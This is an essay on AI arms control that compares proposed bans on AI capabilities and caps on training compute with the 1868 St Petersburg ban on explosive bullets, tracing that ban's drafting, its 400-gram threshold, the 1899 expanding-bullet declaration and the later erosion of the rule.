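# Banning specific AI capabilities or capping compute: the precedent of the 1868 ban on explosive bullets

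## Banning a kind of weapon and capping an amount

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states develop, build, hold or use. In one of the earliest modern examples, the European powers agreed at St Petersburg in 1868 not to fire at each other any explosive or inflammable projectile weighing less than 400 grams. Governments and researchers now debate limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Some want to ban particular capabilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Others want to cap the computing power used to build AI systems. A capability ban resembles the 1868 agreement, which prohibited a defined kind of weapon, while a cap on computing power is more like later treaties that capped the warships each state could have.

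### Kinds, totals and single items

A qualitative limit forbids or restricts a kind of thing, regardless of how many a party has. A quantitative limit restricts how much or how many a party may have. An airline's baggage rules can include both. A ban on fireworks is qualitative, because a passenger with one firework breaks it just as a passenger with fifty does. A limit of 40 kilograms of luggage per passenger is quantitative. It is an aggregate cap, which limits a party's total, and passengers can divide the 40 kilograms among their bags as they like. The airline may also refuse any suitcase over 32 kilograms, because someone has to lift it. This is a per-item threshold, which applies to each item separately and does not limit the total.

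In arms control, a limit on the total tonnage of a fleet is an aggregate cap, and so would be a limit on all the AI chips in one country. A limit on the weight of a single projectile is a per-item threshold. Such a threshold can also define what is banned, as it did in 1868, when the powers banned a class of projectile and set its boundary at 400 grams.

Rules often limit a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure than the thing that worries the rule-makers. A licensing office cannot measure a teenager's judgement at the wheel, so it checks a date of birth. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a similar approach in Cold War arms control. Several treaties limited or banned whole classes of missile, although the real concern was nuclear warheads, because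 each side could observe the other's missiles far more easily than what they carried. As a result, the parties also gave up some missiles with conventional warheads.

### How developers make an AI model

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many tasks, such as writing, translating, programming and analysing images. Its developers build a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and train it on examples rather than writing the rules for each task by hand. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. For each example, the network produces an output, and software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold patterns that nobody deliberately put there.

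Most of the computing happens in the first stage, pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller, selected sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. They then add filters, web access and other software to turn the model into a product. Running the finished model to answer a user's question is called inference, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

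Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. The count is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer; the speed of a chip is a different quantity, in operations per second. As a rough sum,

training compute = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training.

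If a developer runs 20,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A capability is what an AI system can be made to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The words "can be made to" matter because the same weights may produce much better work with a skilful prompt, extra software that lets the model plan and use tools, or more computing time for each answer. Many capabilities are also dual-use, meaning they serve both harmless and harmful purposes. For example, a model that can find flaws in software will help engineers fix them and criminals exploit them.

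Lawmakers can ban a harmful use or ban the thing itself, as they already do with knives. Assault laws forbid stabbing people but not owning a kitchen knife, while some countries forbid owning a flick knife at all. For AI, a use ban forbids doing a certain thing with a system but leaves possession lawful. A capability ban forbids building or holding a system that can do that thing, even if its owner never uses it that way.

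### An input and a result

A compute limit restricts an input to training, whereas a capability ban forbids a result, which is harder to know in advance. A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before starting it, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that the operators of computing facilities may be able to check the figure from outside. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, concedes in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. A regulator enforcing a capability ban must therefore rely on a forecast or wait for a model to test, and by then the developer may already have a model with the banned capability.

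However, compute is only an indirect proxy for risk, since *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) finds it an imperfect indicator of capability, which is itself an imperfect indicator of risk. The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), report that the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that pace, the requirement falls to a sixteenth in three years, so a model that once needed far more compute than a fixed cap allowed can later be trained within it. The requirement is also falling for other kinds of AI, though perhaps at a different rate.

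Lamberth and Scharre thought training was the best point of control, since running a model takes far less compute than training it. But training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a developer can therefore raise a model's capability through inference alone, without adding to the training compute that a regulator would count.

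Capability tests can also miss dangers that testers haven't thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of a global pause mechanism, prefers a compute limit largely for this reason. A compute cap holds back abilities that nobody has identified, along with many harmless ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes using compute to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny and tests to help decide what should follow. That is a sensible approach for a regulator, but it stops well short of banning capabilities or capping compute.

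### What makes a weapon ban hold

Whether states would keep such a rule is a separate matter, and legal scholars have looked for clues in the history of weapons. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) compared attempts to ban crossbows, submarines, aerial bombardment, landmines, cluster munitions, blinding lasers, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By her definition a successful ban is one that states enact and that in practice limits use of the weapon. Eight traits seem to make success more likely:

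- The weapon causes more injury or suffering than its military purpose requires.
- It is indiscriminate by nature: soldiers cannot direct it at a military target, or cannot control its effects.
- It is ineffective.
- Other means exist for reaching the same military objective.
- The prohibition is clear and narrow.
- An earlier treaty or custom already regulates the weapon or a similar one.
- The public is concerned and campaigning groups are active.
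- Enough states commit themselves, including those that make and use the weapon.

Crootof doesn't say how much each of these traits matters, but her examples suggest that some matter more than others. Advocates of nearly every modern ban have argued that the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, so that argument does little to explain why some bans held and others failed. Nearly everyone agrees that nuclear weapons are indiscriminate, and campaigners have opposed them for decades, yet the states that possess them have not given them up. Most failed bans covered extremely effective weapons at a time when nothing else could do the same job.

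Clear wording also has practical benefits. A government wants to know exactly what it is giving up before it joins a treaty. Once it has joined, it is less likely to spend research money on something plainly illegal, and other governments can recognise a breach. Vague wording deters states from joining. The Hague declaration of 1907 forbade dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", and Crootof suspects that more states would have ratified it without that phrase.

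Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, concentrates on the weapons themselves. He calls a weapon regulation-tolerant if states will probably accept legal limits on it, and regulation-resistant if they probably won't. Watts, too, puts effectiveness first, by which he means the power either to win a war or to reach an enemy whom other weapons cannot reach. Disruptiveness is also a strong sign that a weapon is regulation-resistant. Established powers tried to outlaw the crossbow, early firearms and the submarine, all of which threatened their position, and failed each time.

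The remaining criteria are less decisive. Armies that have already fielded a weapon widely tend to resist a ban on it, although a patient campaign can sometimes change their position, as it did with landmines. Weapons are easier to regulate if they are publicly notorious or cause wounds that are unusually hard to treat, such as those from fragments that X-rays cannot detect and surgeons struggle to remove. Weapons that cause ordinary, treatable wounds usually escape regulation. Novelty can help or hinder a ban, because some governments will renounce a weapon they have never relied on, but others keep their options open while its value is unknown. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, stresses that this uncertainty about effectiveness is a reason to expect resistance to rules on weapons that choose their own targets.

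Watts and Crootof disagree about how useful chemical weapons were, which exposes a weakness in the method. Watts attributes the ban on them to their modest military value, while Crootof considers them proven and useful, and so treats the ban as evidence that states sometimes give up weapons that work. If historians judge a weapon's usefulness partly by whether armies gave it up, then the claim that ineffective weapons are easier to ban is nearly true by definition. A weapon's usefulness can help predict whether it will be banned only if someone can estimate that usefulness before the negotiations end.

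Scharre and Lamberth reduced both lists to two factors, desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which covers cruelty to soldiers, danger to civilians and the threat to political or strategic stability. States want to keep the weapon for themselves and deny it to their rivals, and whether they seek a limit depends on the balance between those wishes. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can obey it and verify that others do, and how many of them have to agree. An agreement has its best chance when desirability and feasibility are both high. Because the scheme builds on Crootof and Watts and uses many of the same cases, the similarity of the three accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent.

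It does add two factors, the ability to obey and reciprocity. A country may intend to comply and still be unable to. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both refrained from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German aircraft strayed off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. Reciprocity is the expectation that an enemy will answer in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. By comparison, whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have made little difference.

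In Scharre and Lamberth's survey, complete prohibitions lasted better in war than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances, such as those on submarines and bombers. This complicates Watts's point that a weapon may resist a total ban and still tolerate limits on its use, which might seem to favour use bans over capability bans for AI. States may most readily sign the limits they are least likely to keep in wartime. Peacetime limits on production are a partial exception, as the United States and the Soviet Union managed several complicated ones between them.

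Software differs from shells and ships most in how hard compliance is to verify. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof 2015) merges its author's list of conditions with Watts's, and one of the resulting twelve is that others can identify violations. A missile that selects its own target may look exactly like one that does not. CNAS warns that even if a government admitted inspectors, it could change the software after they left, far faster than it could build another missile. Limiting compute is attractive largely because chips and data centres are physical objects.

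### Four questions for each case

The same questions apply to a bullet, a battleship and an AI model:

1. What exactly does the rule forbid? The answer has to cover both the thing (a kind, a total or a size) and the act, since a state may promise not to use a weapon and go on making it.
2. What does any number in the rule stand for? It may measure the harm itself or act as a proxy for it. It may also mark nothing more than the point at which the parties were able to agree.
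3. What do the parties give up? A promise costs little if the weapon works badly or has a good substitute, and success with a cheap promise is poor evidence about an expensive one.
4. How would anyone notice a breach? Sometimes a surgeon or a satellite will find the evidence. Sometimes only the party that broke the rule will know.

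## The 1868 ban on explosive bullets

In 1863 the Russian army developed the bullet that the powers banned in 1868, originally for use against ammunition wagons. It was a hollow rifle bullet containing a substance that explodes when struck. The charge went off only against something hard, such as the wooden side of a wagon, so a marksman could blow up an enemy battery's ammunition from a distance. Ordinary rifles could fire the bullet, so an army could give its infantry explosive fire without buying new guns.

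Hunters had used exploding bullets on large game since the 1820s. Garibian (2022), in *Pain, medicine and the monitoring of war violence*, mentions the Devisme bullet, a French model of 1857 that hunting parties soon took to the colonies. After Russia introduced its version, Prussia, Austria, Switzerland and Bavaria developed military ones. The British army adopted a design by the inventor Metford, though not as standard ammunition. Another British inventor, Major Fosbery, used explosive bullets from 1863 to find the range in steep mountains, where distance is hard to judge. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026), a report for an organisation of European army commanders, says he also thought that troops could fire them at the enemy, with what he called a "strong moral effect".

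American troops also had explosive bullets. *Ninth International Medical Congress* (1887) summarises a paper by Robert Reyburn, a Washington doctor, who said that about 33,000 were distributed early in the Civil War and that the army soon withdrew them.

In 1867 the Russians modified their bullet so that it also exploded on soft targets, including men and horses. The army's original rules had allowed each soldier only ten explosive bullets and restricted their use, but officials worried that soldiers would fire them at people in the heat of battle. International law already forbade needless injury. Most authorities held that an ordinary bullet was enough to put a man out of the fight, and that the burns and torn tissue from an explosion inside him served no further purpose.

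### From a circular to a conference

In May 1868 the government of Tsar Alexander II sent other governments a circular proposing international regulation of the bullet. All of them replied except the United States. Russia then sent a second circular with a draft protocol, apparently hoping that they would approve it by letter without meeting.

Prussia upset this plan in July by proposing a general rule against excessive harm and an inquiry into other weapons, on the model of the Declaration of Paris of 1856, in which the powers had settled several rules of naval war. Bismarck, the Prussian leader, may have wanted to make the proposal so broad that it would fail, though this is a guess. In its third circular, later that month, Russia accepted that the wider aim called for a conference.

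Britain disliked the wider aim most. Its ambassador in St Petersburg, Andrew Buchanan, said his government was willing to give up explosive bullets but had grave misgivings about a general rule. He argued that nobody could tell how weapons would develop, so the rule would have to be vague, and states would quarrel over it whenever a new weapon appeared. Buchanan also gave a more self-interested reason. Britain had a smaller army than any other great power but at least as much money, industry and inventive talent, so any limit on using mechanical or chemical inventions in war would weaken it compared with its rivals.

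Britain at first refused to attend, and agreed only after France had accepted on condition that the talks covered only explosive bullets. The conference met in the autumn, and other delegates shared some of the British doubts. Trobec quotes the Swedish delegation's remark that "one cannot prejudge the progress of science". The Swedes had in mind the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that France had just adopted, and they asked for rules that left some room for invention. The conference did not grant this, but it did not limit new technology in general either. It put Prussia's principle against excessive injury in the preamble, the introductory part of a treaty, which normally creates no obligations.

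The officials handling the matter did not always understand it. Letters between the British War Office and Foreign Office repeatedly referred to "explosive missals". Nobody informed the Admiralty until the negotiations were over, even though the rule covered naval forces.

### What the text says

The agreement is short, less than a page and a half in the English version that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*. It opens by explaining that an International Military Commission had met to consider forbidding certain projectiles in war "between civilized nations". The preamble then gives the reasons for the ban:

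1. The progress of civilisation should reduce the calamities of war as far as possible.
2. The only legitimate aim of a state at war is to weaken the enemy's military forces.
3. To achieve this, it is enough to disable as many men as possible.
4. Weapons that needlessly worsen the suffering of disabled men, or make their death inevitable, go beyond that aim.
5. Using such weapons would therefore be contrary to the laws of humanity.

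In the third step of their argument, the signatories objected only to suffering that brings no military gain. By this reasoning, a dreadful weapon may be acceptable if it disables enough men, and a less destructive one may be unacceptable if a plain bullet would have disabled them just as well.

Some people reached a similar view of explosive bullets on purely military grounds. Reyburn pointed out that a wounded soldier weakens his own side more than a dead one, because he needs at least two able-bodied men to look after him. The *Pall Mall Gazette*, a London newspaper, had opposed explosive bullets in 1867 because they were more likely to kill outright, which would spare the enemy the trouble of caring for the victims. If they were right, an army gained little by making an ordinary wound fatal.

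In the operative clause, which creates the obligation, the parties renounce "the employment by their military or naval troops" of any projectile that weighs less than 400 grams and is either explosive or charged with fulminating or inflammable substances. This applies only "in case of war among themselves". The title of the authentic French text refers only to "certain projectiles", but the Russian title, in the ICRC's 2018 edition of the *Declaration*, names explosive and incendiary bullets.

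The parties promised to invite other states to join and agreed to a reciprocity clause that bound each of them only towards the others. Under the declaration, France could not fire explosive bullets at Prussian troops, for example, but could fire them at the troops of a state that had not joined. Garibian notes that using the bullets against colonial populations also remained legal.

The ban also lapsed for all sides if a state outside the agreement joined a war between parties to it. If France and Prussia were at war and Spain, which had not signed, joined Prussia's side, France and Prussia could then use explosive bullets against each other as well. The provision protected France from being bound by the ban when Spain was not, but it also made the ban easier to escape.

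This was a practical concern in 1870, when France went to war with Prussia and its German allies. Garibian reports that the French worried because Baden, one of those allies, had not ratified the declaration. But *A look at the Declaration of St. Petersburg of 1868* (Gasser, 1993) states that Baden had acceded on 11 January 1869. If so, Baden's part in the war did not release anyone from the ban.

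Finally, the parties reserved the right to reach a new understanding "whenever a precise proposition shall be drawn up" about future improvements in weapons. They set no date for a review and created no body to conduct one. The word "precise" suited Britain, which had objected to open-ended rules about future inventions.

### How many states joined

Gasser lists seventeen signatories of the 1868 declaration: Austria-Hungary, Bavaria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Great Britain, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Persia, Portugal, Prussia with the North German Confederation, Russia, Sweden and Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and Württemberg. Baden and Brazil acceded in 1869, bringing the total to nineteen. Trobec also gives a total of nineteen, but counts only sixteen states at the conference.

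*St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, an entry on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu, gives a much higher figure of 36 parties. The entry does not name them, and the total may include states that joined later or inherited the obligation from a predecessor. Gasser's list is better evidence for the period just after the conference. It has seventeen signatories, and nineteen parties by the end of 1869. Spain was the only major European state missing, and the United States took no part.

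### Why 400 grams

Abbenhuis (2026), in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, asks why anyone would consider a bullet too violent in a world full of violent weapons. Artillery shells also exploded and tore people apart, but no government at St Petersburg proposed to give them up. *The Times* observed in December 1868 that hand grenades would also remain legal, though they caused similar wounds.

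Russia had hoped to ban only the explosive bullets sensitive enough to explode in flesh and to keep those that worked against ammunition wagons. Another suggestion was to issue explosive bullets only to selected troops, who would be responsible for firing them at permitted targets. That would have required a soldier in the middle of a battle to choose his ammunition to suit each target.

A rule based on sensitivity had other problems. Whether a bullet explodes in a body may depend on its speed and on whether it strikes muscle, bone or a belt buckle. Two bullets that look the same may behave differently because of what is inside them, and an enemy who captured some would have to fire them at a target to tell which kind they were. A government could also switch from the permitted kind to the forbidden kind with a modest change of design, as Russia itself had done between 1863 and 1867.

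The delegates therefore agreed to ban all explosive and fulminating bullets, whatever they were made to hit. But an ordinary artillery shell is also an explosive projectile, and the delegates argued over whether the ban would cover shells, the mitrailleuse, or Congreve rockets, an older type of military rocket. They settled the matter by limiting the ban to projectiles under 400 grams, about the weight of the smallest artillery shell then in use. A typical rifle bullet weighed around 30 grams. Anyone who captured a suspicious round could weigh it and open it to look for a charge.

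The declaration's opening paragraph makes the 400-gram limit sound more principled than it was. It says the commission fixed "the technical limits at which the necessities of war ought to yield" to humanity, which implies that 400 grams was the point at which an explosion became too cruel for its military value. There is no such threshold, since a man struck by a fragment of a 500-gram shell is no better off than one struck by an explosive bullet.

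Trobec calls the 400-gram limit an arbitrary dividing line between rifle and artillery ammunition. Rifle bullets were so much lighter than shells that 200 or 300 grams would have done just as well. But the delegates chose deliberately to ban explosive bullets and allow shells. They thought of an explosive bullet as a weapon against a single enemy, whom a plain bullet would disable anyway, whereas one shell could disable several men. They did not work out the weight at which a projectile begins to disable a second man, so this reasoning does not explain the exact number.

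### A kind, a weight and an act

The ban needed both of its criteria, the explosive charge and the weight. A ban on all projectiles under 400 grams would have outlawed the rifle, and a ban on all explosive projectiles would have outlawed most modern artillery. Together, the criteria covered only a small class of ammunition that armies could do without. The ban was a qualitative limit that used a weight threshold per projectile to define its scope.

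The threshold banned smaller explosive projectiles but allowed larger, more powerful ones, because the delegates were protecting their artillery. Proposed limits on training compute work the other way and apply to the largest AI models. A designer could also escape the 1868 ban by making a projectile heavier, which mattered more once there were weapons between the rifle and the field gun in size.

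The declaration restricted only the use of these bullets in war. A government could still invent, test, make and store them, and could sell them to hunters. The parties did without inspectors because a breach could happen only on a battlefield, where the enemy would see it and had reason to complain.

They also had no reliable way of settling complaints, as the war of 1870–71 soon showed. France and Germany each accused the other of using explosive bullets, and doctors tried to work out from the wounds whether this was true. Garibian describes a soldier whom the French surgeon Amédée Tardieu treated for gunshot wounds in both thighs. One wound had a clear entrance and exit. In the other leg, which the surgeons eventually amputated, they found many tiny pieces of lead and concluded that the bullet had exploded.

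Other doctors were not persuaded by evidence of this kind. One, Thierry, examined a leg in which more than 15 centimetres of the thigh bone had been crushed, and argued that an ordinary bullet could have done this if it had first hit an obstacle and broken up. Another, Nicaise, rejected a German colonel's claim partly because he thought an explosive bullet would have hurt more, while admitting that little was known about the pain such bullets caused. Doctors who discussed the question at Metz mostly concluded that neither army had used the bullets excessively, though some did not rule out isolated cases.

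The rule was much easier to apply to a captured cartridge than to a wound, because a fired explosive bullet left fragments of lead, which soft ordinary bullets could also produce. Possession was legal, so finding unused explosive bullets in an army's stores did not prove that the army had broken the rule.

### Humanity and advantage

The ICRC treats the declaration as a humanitarian achievement. Its 150th-anniversary article, *St. Petersburg Declaration*, calls it the first official renunciation of an inhumane weapon in history. The ICRC finds three lasting principles in the declaration: distinction (which today means separating fighters from civilians), proportionality, and the prohibition of unnecessary suffering. The last is plainly in the preamble. The other two take more interpretation, because the text limits the aim of war to weakening military forces but never mentions civilians.

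The historian Scott Keefer gives more weight to strategy. Infantry weapons had changed little for a century before the 1840s. Rifled muskets with longer range, breech-loading rifles and the mitrailleuse then appeared within about twenty-five years. Keefer argues that governments saw the explosive bullet as the likely next step and wanted to check it, while each guarded its own advantages. Some statements from the 1860s support this. Metford told the War Office that the universal adoption of some such bullet was inevitable, though he was also asking for more money. Trobec notes that during the negotiations Russia expressed fear of a very expensive arms race.

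Keefer's main evidence against the humanitarian reading is the reciprocity clause. He asks why the delegates protected only one another's soldiers if they believed that these wounds were excessive and served no military purpose. The Geneva Convention of 1864, which protected wounded soldiers and those who cared for them, had no explicit clause of this kind. British records strengthen his case, because they show that the government authorised its delegate to sign only after confirming that the declaration would be reciprocal and would not apply to Central Asia.

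A more innocent explanation is that Russia had several potentially hostile neighbours and was reluctant to give up any new weapon unless they did the same, as Crimes of War, a reference site on the laws of war, notes. A state can consider a weapon cruel and still not want to give it up while its enemies keep it. The Declaration of Paris, which Prussia had held up as a model, also bound its parties only towards one another. The comparison with the Geneva Convention is weaker than it looks, because an army can spare the wounded without giving up a weapon that its enemy may keep.

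This explanation works well for a war against Spain or the United States, which could have made their own explosive bullets, but badly for wars in Central Asia and the colonies, where opponents were unlikely to have any. The preamble makes keeping the bullet for those wars harder to excuse, because if the explosion adds nothing useful to a wound, that is true whoever is wounded. A government that insisted on keeping it presumably thought it might be useful there, perhaps for the effect on morale that Fosbery had described.

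The clause is therefore good evidence of what Britain required before it would sign and of the limits of the signatories' humanitarian concern, but weaker evidence of why Russia proposed the ban. According to lagen.nu, the Russian government was unwilling to use the new bullet or to let another country take advantage of it, which is both a humane motive and a strategic one. Acting on either motive required little sacrifice in a European war. Buchanan assured the Russians that Britain did not intend to adopt the bullet, although British research on it had continued throughout the 1860s.

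## What became of the 400-gram line

Within thirty years of the St Petersburg declaration, British troops were firing expanding bullets, which contained no explosive but made wounds much like those of explosive bullets. An expanding bullet has a soft lead core and a hard metal jacket that leaves the tip bare. When it strikes a body, the lead flattens and spreads, so the bullet releases much more of its energy inside the wound instead of passing straight through. The British bullets weighed far less than 400 grams, but the declaration banned projectiles below that weight only if they carried an explosive or inflammable charge.

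The best-known type came from the British arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta. Trobec dates it to 1895, after British soldiers in the colonies found that their new, fully jacketed bullet could go through an attacker without stopping him. In 1898 members of Parliament asked whether the dum-dum broke the St Petersburg declaration. The government could easily answer that the bullet did not explode, but had more trouble denying that it went against the spirit of the agreement.

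Older bullets also expanded on impact, because they were plain lead. At a conference in Brussels in 1874, Sweden proposed extending the 1868 ban to soft lead bullets. The Prussian delegate replied that most continental armies used them and that changing to harder metal would cost too much. Armies then adopted smokeless powder, which drove bullets with so much force that they needed a metal jacket. By 1899 most powers had therefore stopped using expanding bullets for purely technical reasons, and they would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban.

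### A precise formula or a general principle

The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the matter at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, which Tsar Nicholas II had called to limit armaments. The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, defended the dum-dum by arguing that a "civilised" soldier lay down when hit, whereas "savages" kept charging. The Russian delegate, Arthur Raffalovich, answered that this distinction was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age.

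But colonial war does not explain Britain's opposition. Like the 1868 ban, the proposed rule would have bound its parties only in wars with one another, so Britain could have signed it and gone on using the bullets in its colonies. Ardagh recognised this in a memorandum, and wrote that he would have accepted the rule if he had been sure that the ordinary British bullet was good enough for a European war.

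The medical evidence was weaker than the delegates' language suggested. Much of it came from the German surgeon Paul von Bruns, who had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and reported terrible damage. The British surgeon Alexander Ogston objected that these were soft-nosed German Mauser bullets, built differently from the dum-dum, and Ardagh made the same complaint at The Hague. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, protested that the conference was condemning the dum-dum without proof. They were right about the dum-dum. However, British arsenals also made other expanding bullets with effects close to those von Bruns had found, which Ardagh did not mention.

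The Americans wanted the conference to adopt a general principle against bullets that cause excessive injury, because inventors could design new bullets that fell outside a precise description. Other delegations thought a principle would be easier to break, since nobody had defined excessive injury. They also thought armies at war would only accuse one another of breaking it. They preferred a ban that would be certain to remove one type of bullet. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) reports that every delegation except the British and American ones voted for the ban.

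In the final text, the parties agreed not to use bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those with a hard jacket that does not entirely cover the core or has cuts in it. Like the 1868 declaration, the text sets a qualitative limit on use, but it contains no number and defines the forbidden bullet by its construction and behaviour instead of by weight and charge.

Both sides of the argument were partly right. The formula used the jacket as a proxy for the wound, but designers could change the wound without changing the jacket. Ardagh himself thought it would not be "beyond the ingenuity of the inventor" to make a compliant bullet that wounded just as badly. Ogston had pointed out that a bullet's speed and weight caused most of the damage, and the formula covered neither. In 1914 another British medical writer, W. F. Stevenson, noted that Germany's new pointed bullet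 tended to tumble inside the body, with grievous results, though its jacket was intact.

Anyone can check a cartridge for an exposed tip. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, describe the 1899 ban as a treaty based on technical specifications, report that states have widely adhered to it, and call it effective for more than 100 years. The ban's narrowness made it easy to get around but also easy to obey. The treaty does not cover police forces, which commonly use expanding bullets today.

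Britain refused to sign the declaration in 1899 but still withdrew the dum-dum and its British-made equivalent, the Mark IV. Chas reports that almost no British newspaper defended the bullet during the Boer War of 1899–1902. When Britain accepted the declaration in 1907, its military delegate, Sir Edmond Elles, explained that a document signed by some thirty powers carried weight even with a government that had refused to sign it. Some officers still feared meeting an enemy with better bullets and recommended signing only if every state did.

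The Americans tried again in 1907 to replace the formula with a general ban on bullets that wound more than necessary. The conference ruled the proposal out of order because the subject was not on its agenda. The United States has never joined the declaration.

### Small projectiles with new targets

The 400-gram limit was easy to accept partly because armies in 1868 had little use for explosive projectiles larger than a rifle bullet but smaller than an artillery shell. Aircraft created a use for them. An ordinary bullet made only a small leak in a hydrogen airship, but an explosive or incendiary bullet could set it alight, and both sides in the First World War fired such ammunition in the air. The gunners were often shooting at a machine with men inside it, so the distinction between people and objects was already hard to apply.

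In 1923 a commission of jurists drew up rules for air warfare at The Hague. Article 18 declared that explosive, incendiary and tracer projectiles were not prohibited when fired by or against aircraft. It added that this applied to parties to the 1868 declaration as well as to other states. Governments never adopted the rules as a treaty, but Article 18 described what their air forces were already doing.

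Vehicles also created demand for small explosive and incendiary rounds. A plain bullet may pierce a lightly armoured vehicle and do little harm beyond the hole, but a combined-effects round pierces the armour and then burns or bursts inside. A 12.7 mm projectile of this kind weighs about 43 grams and a typical 20 mm cannon shell about 100, both far below the old 400-gram limit. Since the Vietnam War, soldiers have also fired 40 mm grenades from hand-held launchers, and a common American type weighs about 230 grams with its cartridge case.

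A party that uses any of this ammunition against another party violates the wording of the 1868 declaration. Trobec cites legal writers who conclude that the operative clause has lost its practical importance, and others who note that governments hardly protested the change. The parties had reserved the right to agree on new rules as weapons improved, but they never amended the 400-gram limit. Armies acquired the weapons, and lawyers then reinterpreted the rule.

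The legal scholar Tom Ruys, whose account Trobec follows, groups the changes into three exceptions. States accept small explosive projectiles in air warfare, even against people, and on land against vehicles and equipment. They also accept some projectiles meant for people, as long as hitting a person doesn't set them off, as with a grenade on a timer. Ruys concludes that the ban now mainly covers "single-enemy" ammunition, which explodes inside the one person it hits.

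The exception for grenades is awkward because most 40 mm grenades explode on impact. A soldier usually fires one at the ground or a wall near several people, and the fragments wound them. Whether ammunition is meant for a single enemy therefore explains states' tolerance of these grenades better than the type of fuse does. The delegates of 1868 spared artillery shells for a similar reason, that one shell could disable several men, and this reasoning has outlasted their 400-gram limit.

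### The XM25

The XM25, an American shoulder-fired weapon, shows how much the modern reading differs from the old text. It fired a 25 mm explosive round at people sheltering behind walls or in ditches. A laser measured the distance to the cover, the soldier added a little to it, and the weapon set the round to burst in the air just beyond the cover so that fragments hit whoever was there. The round weighed well under 400 grams and was meant to wound people, so its makers could not defend it as a weapon against vehicles.

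The 1868 text prohibits the XM25 because its round is explosive and weighs less than 400 grams. Ruys's reading permits it because the round bursts in the air over an area and so resembles a grenade more than a bullet. *The XM25 Individual Semi-automatic Airburst Weapon System* (2013) concludes that the weapon is illegal because its projectile is too light, will foreseeably explode inside some of the people it hits, and is likely to cause needless injury.

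The argument from weight is too broad, because it would also outlaw the 40 mm grenade, which armies have used for decades without serious objection. Foreseeable explosions inside the body are a better reason for concern. Some rounds will hit a person before they reach the distance at which they are set to explode, and how much this matters depends on how often it happens. Lawyers must decide whether to judge a weapon by its intended use or by everything it can be expected to do. The US Army tried the XM25 in Afghanistan and later cancelled it, and no court ruled on the question.

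### The quarrel over the Raufoss round

Governments had already argued about this over a much smaller projectile. The 12.7 mm Multipurpose round, made by Nammo at Raufoss in Norway, contains a hard penetrating core, an incendiary mixture and a small explosive charge. Heavy machine guns and large sniper rifles both fire it, and a soldier can aim the rifles at one person a long way off.

The ICRC feared that the round was in effect an explosive bullet. In early 1999 it commissioned tests on material that imitates human tissue and concluded that the round was likely to explode inside a person. Nammo ran its own tests and replied that the round generally passed through the body before exploding.

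W. Hays Parks, a lawyer who reviewed new weapons for the US Army, took the company's side. He writes that at long range the round explodes only if it hits a light metal plate about 2 mm thick, though a thinner plate can be enough at short range and a sharp angle. It then explodes five milliseconds later. Parks argues that this delay nearly eliminated the risk of an explosion in soft tissue, compared with earlier rounds, and that the projectile the ICRC had criticized was therefore more humane than they were.

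At 800 metres per second, a bullet travels 4 metres in five milliseconds, so it would be well clear of a man's body before it exploded. If the delay works as Parks describes, the ICRC should have seen almost no explosions in its tissue substitute. Either the delay was often much shorter than his figure, or the tests were unlike a real hit. Bone, body armour and equipment can also set the round off in a way that soft tissue might not.

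Government experts met in Geneva in 1999 at the ICRC's invitation. They agreed that targeting soldiers with a projectile that would foreseeably explode in the body would be contrary to the purpose of the 1868 declaration, but they did not agree that the Raufoss round was such a projectile. The American army took a similar legal position. An army opinion, reproduced by Case Matrix Network, a legal service for people who investigate war crimes, says that the law forbids using a bullet against people if it "will explode on impact with the human body".

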